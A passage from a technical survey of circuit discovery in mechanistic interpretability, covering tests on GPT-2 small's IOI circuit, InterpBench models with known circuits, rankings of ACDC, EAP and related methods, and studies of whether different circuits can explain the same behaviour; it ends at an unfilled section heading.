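Models for such a study already exist, because Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) trained and released five copies of GPT-2 small from different random seeds. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-2 models from this collection to look for MLP units that respond to the same text in every copy. Only 1–5% of units did. This makes it less likely that an account relying on particular units, such as the ten in MLP block 10 that together produce a rough greater-than comparison, would hold in a retrained model. Claims about roles are less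 affected, because a retrained model could spread the same computation over different units.

No one seems to have published a full IOI analysis of the Stanford copies. The closest evidence comes from the Pythia models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits for IOI, greater-than and other simple tasks through training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The overall algorithm stayed the same as training went on, although the heads that filled a role sometimes changed and circuit sizes fluctuated considerably. Similar kinds of heads appeared in models of different sizes after similar amounts of training text.

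This makes it plausible that a retrained GPT-2 small would have something like name movers and S-inhibition heads, though probably in other places. It's weaker evidence than a rerun would be, because checkpoints from one training run share most of their history, and researchers who search a new model for known kinds of heads are more likely to find those than an unfamiliar mechanism. There is also reason to expect the details to differ, since the ACC++ circuits for IOI grouped differently in Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small. Those two models differ in training data, design and random start, so only the Stanford copies could show how much of that difference is due to chance.

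## Testing discovery methods on circuits that are known

Nobody knows the true IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, but researchers often judge a new discovery method by how much of Wang and colleagues' circuit it recovers. This test is partly circular because Wang and colleagues found their heads by path patching. A method that also patches, or that approximates patching as EAP does, will tend to find the same heads even where patching gives the wrong answer. A method that works differently is penalized for every head it correctly finds that patching missed.

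Copying tests and UNPACK's traces support parts of the reference circuit without any patching, so it isn't arbitrary, but it has gaps. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) replaced the output of one component of GPT-2 small at a time with its value from another prompt, over 10,000 IOI prompts. Replacing the first MLP block gave a wrong answer 99.9% of the time, yet the reference circuit omits that block and every other MLP block. For the other components, the median error rate was 1.4% inside the circuit and 0.8% outside it, and some components outside the circuit mattered more than some inside.

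Researchers can check a method against the truth only if they know the circuit in advance, which means building a model around it.

### A program turned into weights

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to transformer components. An elementwise operation changes each position separately and becomes an MLP block. A select-aggregate operation averages values from chosen positions and becomes an attention head.

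One of their programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". On the input "xacx" it works like this:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this token "x"? (first MLP block) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average so far (head in the second layer) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input embedding, the thirteenth records whether the current token is x, and the fourteenth holds the fraction of tokens so far that are x. The first MLP block computes the thirteenth number. The attention head in the second layer then attends equally to every position up to the current one and writes the average of those values into the fourteenth. The first attention layer and the second MLP block do nothing, so the circuit is known with certainty to run from the embedding through one MLP block and one head to the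 output.

Models compiled by Tracr differ from trained networks in several ways. Each variable has a direction in the residual stream that nothing else uses, most of the weights and activations are zero, and there are no normalisation layers. A discovery method could do well on such a model by exploiting these properties and then fail on GPT-2 small.

### Training a network around a known circuit

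InterpBench is Gupta and colleagues' collection of 86 small transformers that have known circuits but get their weights from training. Most of them start from a compiled Tracr model. Gupta and colleagues assign each of its components to a component in the same layer of a new network, which has up to four heads per layer, so some heads remain unassigned. They then train the new network by strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which uses three losses:

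$$\underbrace{\ell\big(H_{V\leftarrow s}(b),\;N_{V'\leftarrow s}(b)\big)}_{\text{circuit}}\qquad \underbrace{\ell\big(y_b,\;N_{U\leftarrow s}(b)\big)}_{\text{strictness}}\qquad \underbrace{\ell\big(y_b,\;N(b)\big)}_{\text{behaviour}}$$

Here $H$ is the compiled model, $N$ is the new network, $b$ and $s$ are two inputs, and $y_b$ is the right answer for $b$. The circuit loss replaces a component $V$ of the compiled model and its counterpart $V'$ in the new network with their values on $s$, and rewards the new network for giving the same output as the compiled model. The strictness loss replaces an unassigned component $U$ and penalises any departure from the right answer. The behaviour loss rewards the right answer without any intervention.

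To see why strictness matters, suppose the program computes $3x+2$. The assigned component could compute that while two unassigned components add $x$ and $-x$. These cancel, so the circuit and behaviour losses are both zero. Replacing just one of them with its value on another input changes the output, and the strictness loss penalises that change. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without this loss, components outside the intended circuit did affect the output.

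The 16 models in the main evaluation were trained until both kinds of intervention gave the intended result on every validation input. Their unassigned components were replaced one at a time, which wouldn't catch two components that back each other up. For 69 later models, a random half of the unassigned components were replaced together to discourage such backups.

Gupta and colleagues checked the realism of InterpBench's SIIT models in two main ways. For the "x" program, they compared the weights in the first MLP block's output matrix of the Tracr and SIIT models with those of a normally trained network. The KL divergence from the normal network's weights was 6.87 for the Tracr model and 0.16 for the SIIT model. They also ran ACDC at many thresholds on all three kinds of network, ablated whatever ACDC rejected, and recorded the accuracy. Over five programs, the correlation with the normal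 networks' accuracies was 0.80 for the SIIT models and 0.57 for the Tracr models. Both checks show that InterpBench models resemble other tiny networks trained on the same programs, but neither compares them with a language model.

Known circuits also fall short when tested by ablation. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, accuracy on the 14 classification programs ranged from 63% to 100%. In the model for the "x" program, almost every output changed by more than 0.05. Gupta and colleagues suggest that ablating so many components at once pushes the activations outside their normal range. If so, even a correct circuit can get a poor faithfulness score, and the IOI circuit's failure to recover all of the logit difference is weaker evidence against that circuit than it seems.

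### How the methods scored

Gupta and colleagues tested ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Subnetwork Probing. Subnetwork Probing learns a mask over the model's nodes or edges, with a penalty that favors keeping few of them. They scored each method by its edge AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen non-circuit edge. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares the other methods with ACDC over the 16 models.

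| Method | Chance that a random ACDC score is higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.54 | 0.028 |
| Subnetwork Probing, nodes | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is substantially better than both forms of Subnetwork Probing and as good as EAP-IG. The effect sizes don't quite support this. ACDC's advantage over the edge version of Subnetwork Probing (0.54) is slightly smaller than its advantage over EAP-IG (0.56), and both fall below the paper's own threshold for a "small" effect. Failing to find a significant difference on 16 models also doesn't show that two methods are equal. The only large gaps are between ACDC and EAP, and between ACDC and the node version of Subnetwork Probing.

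EAP's poor result may come from how the models were built. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the SIIT models, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection, and EAP fails when gradients vanish.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, reran all five methods on another set of 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench. They also measured how many of the true edges each method found when it could keep no more edges than the true circuit has. (CMD measures how far a method's circuits depart from the model's behaviour, so lower is better.)

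| Method | Edge AUROC (median) | Precision at true size (median) | Recall at true size (median) | CMD (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.168 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork Probing, nodes | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.138 |

EAP did much better here, at least on the typical model. The two studies used different models, and it isn't clear which difference between them explains the better result.

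The more important result is the gap between the AUROC and the other columns. ACDC, EAP-IG and EAP all have an AUROC of at least 0.96, but when they select as many edges as the true circuit has, they miss about two-fifths of the true edges. The AUROC can still be high because circuit edges are rare, with the median circuit containing 5.7% of the edges in its graph. Suppose a graph has 262 edges, of which 15 are in the circuit, and a method ranks nine of the 15 at the top, then 15 wrong edges, then the other six. Only 90 of the 3,705 pairs of one true and one wrong edge are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.98. But the top 15 edges include only nine true ones, so their Jaccard index with the true circuit is 9/21, or 0.43.

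### Preserving behaviour and finding the right edges

The last column comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025. Its two main measures for circuits need no known circuit. Let $f(k)$ be the faithfulness of a method's circuit when it keeps a fraction $k$ of the edges:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(k)\rvert\,dk$$

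Outperforming the full model improves a circuit's CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) but worsens its CMD (circuit–model distance). Both metrics are areas, which researchers estimate from circuits of ten sizes, between 0.1% and 100% of the edges.

Four-fifths of the range of $k$ lies above 0.2, so both measures mostly reflect circuits that keep more than 20% of the edges, several times as many as a typical known circuit has.

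Tan and colleagues' results show that a method can preserve behaviour better than another and still find fewer of the true edges. The edge version of Subnetwork Probing preserved behaviour almost as well as ACDC but found fewer of the true edges. EAP found more true edges than Subnetwork Probing, but its score on CMD, the MIB measure where lower is better, was more than three times as high. A high place in an MIB ranking based on these measures, including later rankings of methods that combine several others, is therefore much stronger evidence that a method preserves behaviour than that it finds the right edges.

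### How much the benchmark contains

To get more test models, Tan and colleagues applied SIIT to 30 more programs from TracrBench, a collection of RASP programs, and checked whether each trained network reproduced its program's behaviour on new inputs. Eight did, 21 did not, and one program didn't compile within the time limit. InterpBench had already used 59 TracrBench programs, so the remaining ones may have been harder. Either way, the models available for testing are those that suit this training procedure, and discovery methods may do better on them than on circuits that are hard to train.

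The existing benchmark also contains many duplicate circuits. Tan and colleagues dropped 48 InterpBench models because their circuits matched those of eight others, once they counted a head's query, key and value inputs as one. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, counted an average of 1.94 components per circuit across 84 InterpBench circuits, with a maximum of ten. Even Gupta and colleagues' original 16 models may be less varied than they seem, because eight of them implement programs that only transform or label each token separately (reversing each word, for instance), which takes a single MLP block. The p-values above are calculated as if each model were separate evidence.

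Khan and colleagues used the benchmark to test claims about components' roles. They gave language-model agents the circuits and asked what each component does. The best agent chose the correct category out of five for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. They left out IOI because an agent might remember the published answer.

### Recovering circuits that people found by hand

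ACDC's results on hand-made circuits depend a good deal on what counts as success. In Conmy and colleagues' 2023 study, ACDC had perfect precision on the greater-than task but found only 26% of the hand-made circuit's edges. According to Gupta and colleagues, that study found ACDC and Subnetwork Probing about equally good at recovering hand-made circuits, whereas InterpBench found a clear difference between ACDC and the node version of Subnetwork Probing. Syed and colleagues found that EAP did better than ACDC on hand-made circuits, but ACDC had the higher AUROC in both runs on known circuits. Circularity can't easily explain this reversal, since both methods rely on patching or an approximation to it.

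In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran six algorithms from their CircuitKIT library on IOI in GPT-2 small. They used 256 prompts for discovery and one seed, and compared each algorithm's 15 highest-ranked components with 15 heads from the published circuit.

| Algorithm | Published heads in the top 15 | Faithfulness (patching) | Faithfulness (zero ablation) |
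|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-GP | 10 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP | 9 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that adapts the path between the two prompts to the model. IBCircuit learns a mask. CD-T splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and tracks both through the model, using no gradients or corrupted prompts. Fifteen components picked at random from 156 would include one or two of the published heads.

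The three methods that approximate patching agree best with a circuit that was itself found by patching. We would expect this if the test is circular, but also if the published circuit is right. ACDC also uses patching and did badly, though Seth and colleagues attribute this to forcing its edges into a circuit with a fixed number of components. The difference between nine heads and ten is not meaningful with only one seed.

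The evidence doesn't fully support Seth and colleagues' claim that CD-T found a faithful circuit sharing no heads with the published one. Twelve of CD-T's top 15 components are MLP blocks, which is every MLP block in GPT-2 small, so only three could be heads. The reference circuit includes no MLP blocks, so all 12 are counted as mistakes, although the model can't do the task without the first MLP block. The faithfulness scores are also for circuits larger than these 15 components, and CD-T's larger circuit may well include some of the published heads.

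### Methods that read the weights

Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues tested a method that uses only the weights, so their rankings can't be used to judge composition scores. The closest is Tan and colleagues' adaptation of PGExplainer, a tool for explaining the predictions of graph neural networks. It scores each edge from a fixed description of the weights along it, but it learns to do so by running the model with some edges corrupted. Tan and colleagues calculated its median AUROC as 0.950 from MIB's ten circuit sizes and 0.887 from every possible cut-off.

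Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to recover whole RASP programs from Tracr weights. This tests a weight-based method against a known answer, but on the easiest kind of model. Each variable in a Tracr model has its own direction, so two components either share a direction or don't, and a composition score should show which.

InterpBench would be a better test. Its IOI model has a residual stream of 64 numbers and heads that each use 16 directions. If the directions are unrelated and used equally, two heads have a composition score of about 0.125 by chance. One dedicated channel raises the score only to about 0.133, so the channel is as hard to spot as it would be in GPT-2 small. Weight-based methods would still have one advantage, because models built from Tracr programs have no normalisation layers to distort what one component reads from another.

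### What a pass means for GPT-2 small

Gupta and colleagues regard InterpBench as a minimum standard, arguing that a method that can't find its circuits won't give faithful results on large language models. This is reasonable for most methods, but less so for EAP if training the benchmark's models flattened the gradients that EAP needs.

A good score shows that a method can find a small, sharply defined circuit in a model that does only one thing. Single components have much weaker effects in GPT-2 small. Replacing a typical component of the circuit changes the answer 99% of the time in InterpBench's IOI model, compared with 1.4% for the published circuit in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small is also larger, with about twenty times as many edges as the largest graph in Tan and colleagues' test, which had 1,520. Methods that miss two-fifths of the edges in these easier conditions probably miss at least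 as large a share in GPT-2 small, so any circuit that an automated search finds there is likely to have many wrong or missing edges.

Success on InterpBench is also weak evidence that a discovery method will work on models that can reach an answer in more than one way. The strictness loss penalises any component outside the intended circuit that affects the answer, so InterpBench models usually have only one route. GPT-2 small has backup heads, and nothing in its training penalised a second route.

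## Whether two different circuits can both be correct

When two searches of GPT-2 small return different circuits for the same task, it is natural to conclude that at least one search went wrong. Written out, the argument is:

1. The model produces the behaviour by one mechanism, and one circuit corresponds to that mechanism.
2. A correct method finds that circuit.
3. Two methods found different circuits.
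4. So at least one of the methods is not correct.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so both circuits can be correct only if at least one premise is false. Sometimes the circuits only appear to differ because one lists heads and the other lists edges. If they still differ after conversion to the same units, both can be correct only if a premise about mechanisms or methods is false.

A "correct method" could mean one that returns the circuit the model uses, or one whose circuits pass every test researchers apply. If several circuits pass, two methods can be correct in the second, weaker sense and still disagree. A model could also have one mechanism that corresponds to several circuits. This happens, for example, when two edges do the same job and ACDC keeps only one.

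*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested the first premise on networks small enough to check every possibility. The same group later wrote *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*.

### Every explanation of a toy network

A statistical model is identifiable if the data could determine a single set of parameters. Méloux and colleagues apply the idea to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard. If two incompatible explanations both meet the standard, we couldn't choose between them even with unlimited data.

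Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible sub-network with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to label every unit in each of these circuits with a logic gate that fitted its activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

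A second network trained on XOR shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. The table gives the activation of one hidden unit, inferred from the cut-offs in the paper. NAND is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and NOR is 1 only if both inputs are 0.

| Inputs equal to 1 | Unit's activation | Read as NAND (cut at −0.003) | Read as NOR (cut at 0.321) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
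| One | between −0.003 and 0.321 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

A neighbouring unit can be read in the same two ways. A researcher can call the first unit NAND and the second NOR, or the reverse, and the later units compute XOR either way. XOR is 1 exactly when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0.

This example also shows why the totals overstate the problem. The unit has three levels of activation, and the ambiguity arises because Méloux and colleagues allow only labels with two values. The label "number of inputs equal to 1" would describe the unit without conflict. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only in edges they don't need, because the search did not require circuits to be minimal. A working circuit with six optional edges would count as 64 circuits. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation.

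A stricter causal test also failed to single out one algorithm. The researchers took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the first network that might store each algorithm's intermediate values. To check a location, they copied its activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different mappings from intermediate values to locations in the network.

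The median number of explanations (labelled circuits) per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. GPT-2 small is far larger than these networks but also has far more to learn, so the two trends can't be extrapolated to it.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Joining any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a working circuit for the whole network.

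The toy results show that a behaviour can have more than one valid explanation, but they don't show that GPT-2 small has several mechanisms for IOI. Whether having several explanations matters also depends on what they are used for. Any of the 85 circuits predicts the toy network's answers perfectly, but someone who wanted to disable the behaviour by deleting one circuit would need to know whether another could take over.

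### Different edges with the same effect

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The sequences consisted of random words, so the experimenters could choose words that were more or less common in the training text without changing the task. They used three samples of prompts for each of four frequency bands and for a control condition that mixed the bands. Running ACDC on every sample in every model gave 75 circuits.

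The circuits differed somewhat by frequency band. In all five models, two circuits from the same band overlapped more than two from different bands.

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Gain on other bands, as a share of gain on own band | Share of circuit accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% | 71% |
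| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% | 14% |

Edges found in only one band can also be useful for the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one band. In Pythia-160M, this raised accuracy by 30.4 percentage points on that band and by 28.2 points on the others, so 93% of the benefit carried over. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 2.8 points. A difference in edges is therefore not enough to show that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

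The edges common to all five conditions were not enough on their own to recover the full circuits' performance, especially in the largest model. But the edges found in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% of it in every model above 70 million parameters. The edges common to all five included most of the expected copying mechanism, in which previous-token heads feed induction heads. In Pythia-1B, every head that the experimenters had labelled as an induction head was in this shared part of the circuit.

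Repeating the search within a band showed even more clearly that different circuits can do the same job. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from a band, but each circuit was about as accurate on the other samples as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many equally good subgraphs. On this account, each model has one mechanism for the task, but the argument from disagreement fails because more than one circuit can correspond to that mechanism.

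#### Which edges stay active in the test

A test of whether two sets of edges are interchangeable has to switch off the other edges. Edge-level evaluation does this by keeping only the edges in the circuit. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. If a circuit contains the edge from head A to head B but not the one from A to head C, source-level evaluation keeps both.

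Source-level evaluation, like ablating whole heads, gives the same score to any two circuits whose edges come from the same components. The scores can also be much too high. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% by themselves, and source-level evaluation raised it by 85 points. The smallest increase was 22 points, in Pythia-70M.

#### A case with a real difference

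Circuits would also all look interchangeable if the test could never detect a difference. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or recall an answer memorised during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, separate ablations confirmed that, after the first layer, copying depended on the attention heads and recall on the MLP blocks.

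The experimenters then ran the same search and comparison on those six models. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. For different rules, the index was 0.21. A circuit for one rule was only 58% accurate on prompts for the other, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%.

The procedure can therefore detect a real difference, at least when the two mechanisms use different kinds of component. It could still miss a subtler difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that their comparison of bands would usually detect an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, but could miss anything smaller.

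#### How strong the case for one mechanism is

Edges found in only one band did help that band slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to resample ablation, because the advantage disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros. In the three largest models, though, zero ablation reduced the total gain to less than half a point, which left almost nothing to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, at 5 to 7 points, but not statistically significant. So the evidence doesn't exclude a small amount of specialisation.

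They also swapped residual streams between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output matched the answer for the prompt the stream came from at least 94% of the time. The swap worked best late in the network, for instance at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By then the stream probably contains the answer, so two different mechanisms that wrote it in the same format would both pass this test.

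A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Circuits from different bands shared only some of their edges, and 94–99% of the benefit of band-specific edges carried over to other bands.

None of these tests measured differences in what a component does at particular token positions or in the signals it receives. Franco and colleagues found that name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small receives nearly opposite query signals depending on the order of the names. Two circuits can therefore do the same thing with different edges, or work differently even though they contain the same heads.

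### Thousands of searches on one task

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a much less reassuring conclusion about GPT-2 small. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same account of a model if they used the same tool with different reasonable settings. This matters in practice because the EU AI Act requires companies to document how their high-risk AI systems work, and a circuit could be part of that documentation.

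Mahale varied seven settings on the IOI task, including the scoring method, the kind of ablation, the output measure and the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven scoring methods crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations. The rule for choosing a circuit's size found no acceptable circuit for 8,279 of these. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a claim about where the circuit mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed).

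| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Median Jaccard index of two circuits | 0.04 |
| Pairs with different claims | 73.2% |
| Pairs with different claims, using the same output measure | 59.4% |
| Pairs of equal-sized circuits with different layer claims | 27.1% |
| The same comparison for random circuits | 38.2% |
| Agreement on whether a single prompt is answered correctly | 60.3% |
| Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) | 0.015 |

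The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the usable combinations. The next, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%.

Mahale proposes a rule for when a claim is stable enough to file, called filability. Let $\pi^*$ be the share of settings that produce the most common claim, and $\alpha$ the share of disagreement a regulator will tolerate. The claim is filable if

$$\pi^* \ge 1-\alpha$$

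With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the settings would have to give the same claim, so these claims fall well short. The rule lets people avoid deciding which settings are best, but the result depends on which settings they count as reasonable and how many versions of each they include. Adding a few poor options could make a sound claim fail.

#### How much comes from circuit size

The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, with 2,492 at the minimum and 2,067 at the maximum. When a 10,000-edge circuit contains every edge of a 10-edge circuit, their Jaccard index is still only 0.001.

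In the published counts, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of all pairs. This limits the index to 0.04 or less for those pairs, even if the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger. The median of 0.04 therefore results mostly from differences in size, and is little evidence of whether the searches found conflicting edges.

Comparing only circuits of equal size removes this problem but creates another, because the disagreement rate varies greatly with size. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same claim, and so did random circuits of those sizes, because circuits that large touch nearly every component. When the claim includes the size class, 27.5% of equal-sized pairs disagree overall, and pairs of 10-edge circuits account for about 87% of those disagreements.

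Circuits that are neither tiny nor large enough to include nearly everything also often lead to different claims. This happened for 51% of pairs of circuits with 1,000 edges and 57% of pairs with 2,000 edges, so reporting the dominant layers from one such search would be risky.

Mahale says that "early layers" and "late layers" contradict each other as accounts of the same behaviour. They do contradict each other as claims about where most of the circuit lies, but one search could report early layers and another late layers without the two having found different mechanisms. The published IOI circuit spans the whole model, with four of its 26 heads in the first four layers and 15 in the last four, so each search could keep a different part of it.

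#### What a kappa near zero means

If two circuits were interchangeable, we might expect them to succeed and fail on the same prompts. Cohen's kappa measures whether they do so more often than chance would predict:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of prompts on which the circuits agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Mahale found an average kappa of 0.015 and argues, in direct reply to Bayat Makou and colleagues, that circuits whose answers are uncorrelated can't be versions of one mechanism.

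That doesn't follow, for a different reason at each end of the range of sizes. Accuracy ranged from about 51% to 95%. A circuit that chooses correctly between two names 51% of the time is close to guessing at random, so two such circuits would have a kappa near zero whatever mechanism the model uses.

When two circuits are both accurate, kappa depends on very few prompts. Suppose each is right on 190 of 200 prompts. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 90.5% of the prompts and have a kappa of zero. Yet both would be right on at least 180 prompts. Kappa would be low only because they rarely erred on the same prompts. Those errors could easily come from the values substituted for the rest of the model, which Mahale deliberately varied.

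The same calculation weakens an argument on the other side. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that in the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of individual prompts, and they take this as a sign that there aren't differences between circuits that don't show up in average scores. Their circuits had average accuracies between 88% and 96% in those models. If two circuits' errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 79% of prompts at 88% accuracy and 92% at 96%. So these circuits, too, may agree barely more often than they would by chance. The two studies may therefore have similar results on this measure, despite their opposite interpretations.

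### Why the conclusions differ

Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method and changed only the words in the prompts. For each model, they chose a pruning threshold that kept at least 80% of its accuracy, and nearly all the resulting circuits met that standard, so their conclusion is about circuits that work. Mahale changed the search instead, and included many circuits that don't work.

The rule for accepting circuits made this worse. For three of the four output measures, it rejected 63–78% of combinations, but for the fourth, comprehensiveness, it rejected almost none. Combinations using comprehensiveness therefore made up 52% of the sample instead of the planned 25%. Comprehensiveness usually means how much removing something harms performance. If Mahale's version works the same way, a 10-edge circuit could qualify because the model needs those edges, even though they can't perform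 the task by themselves.

The search methods also differ in quality. Mahale used fast, gradient-based methods such as EAP. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried EAP-IG as a check. In the four larger models, its circuits kept only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79–99%. Some of the variation on IOI is therefore probably approximation error. But the Pythia result can't be extended to all published circuits, because many come from gradient-based methods.

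The tasks also differ. Copying a random sequence leaves little room for alternative mechanisms. IOI in GPT-2 small involves backup heads, and its circuits differ depending on the order of the names, so different searches may sometimes be finding different parts of what the model does. It's quite possible that Pythia has one mechanism for copying while GPT-2 small has several overlapping ones for IOI.

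The evidence from Mahale is also the less established of the two, because it comes from a single-author preprint about one model and one task. In its favour, the plan and thresholds were public before the main experiment, and the paper reports where circuit size distorts its averages. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. For now, the paper is good evidence that an analyst's settings can change what gets reported about IOI, but weak evidence that GPT-2 small has many mechanisms for it.

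### Telling redundancy from a failed search

Different circuits can come from an unstable search, from several subgraphs that reproduce the behaviour equally well, or from a model that has several working routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues report direct evidence of the first two, but not of the third. When they removed a circuit's edges and left everything else intact, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to 0.44% for the other six. This counts against completely separate routes, because a model with an independent second route would have kept working.

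An experimenter can test two circuits, A and B, by running each one alone, at edge level, on the same prompts and with the same replacement values. Each circuit should also work on the prompts used to find the other. If only one does, the search that found the other circuit probably failed. Rerunning each search on a new sample of prompts also helps, because the difference between A and B means little if either method's circuits vary just as much from sample to sample.

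The next step is to remove edges from the intact model. "A-only" edges are those in A but not B, and "B-only" edges are those in B but not A. The table uses invented logit differences, with a baseline of 3.5 for the full model.

| Explanation | Remove A-only | Remove B-only | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sets can replace each other | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| The model needs neither set | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
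| The model needs both sets | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| The model needs only the A-only edges | 1.0 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

In the first case, the model itself is redundant, and both circuits can be correct in the sense that each is enough to produce the behaviour. In the second, the circuits differ only in edges that don't matter, at least in the intact model. In the third, both circuits are missing edges that matter, and in the fourth, only B is. If a circuit with missing edges still works when run alone, the ablation is probably making up for them, and a different ablation should reveal that they are missing. Removing the same number of random edges from similar layers shows how much of each drop in performance is general damage.

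The results are easy to misread without the joint removal. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied Mamba-2, a language model that carries a compressed memory forward through the text instead of attending back to earlier tokens. They compared two sets of heads chosen by how strongly they respond to the start of a text. The sets shared only 13 of 254 heads, yet removing the second did at least as much damage as removing the first. This is good evidence that neither set is the whole circuit. But the two sets look more like parts of a larger circuit than substitutes for each other, since removing one of two substitutes should do little harm while the other remains.

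For another pair of sets in the largest Mamba-2 model, removing both did more damage than the sum of removing each alone. Jiang and Zhang conclude that the parts where these sets differ are not redundant. In the table, though, the sets that can replace each other show the same pattern. The damage is 0.1 when either is removed alone and 3.0 when both are removed. More-than-additive damage therefore doesn't rule out that one set partly backs up the other.

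When two sets of components can replace each other, both may be active all the time, or one may do little until the other is damaged, as several backup name movers in the IOI circuit do. In the second case, only one of the circuits describes how the model normally produces its answer, and the other describes what it can fall back on. An experimenter can distinguish the two cases by using path patching to measure each set's direct effect before removing anything.

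Kappa could also help, but it needs a baseline. An experimenter could run one circuit twice with different replacement values and calculate its agreement with itself. If that agreement is also near zero, a low kappa between two circuits isn't evidence that they work differently. It would also help to test the circuits on prompts where GPT-2 small often makes mistakes, such as IOI sentences that repeat both names. A circuit that follows the model's mechanism should reproduce the model's errors, and GPT-2 small makes very few on ordinary IOI prompts.

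## What agreement and disagreement should do to confidence

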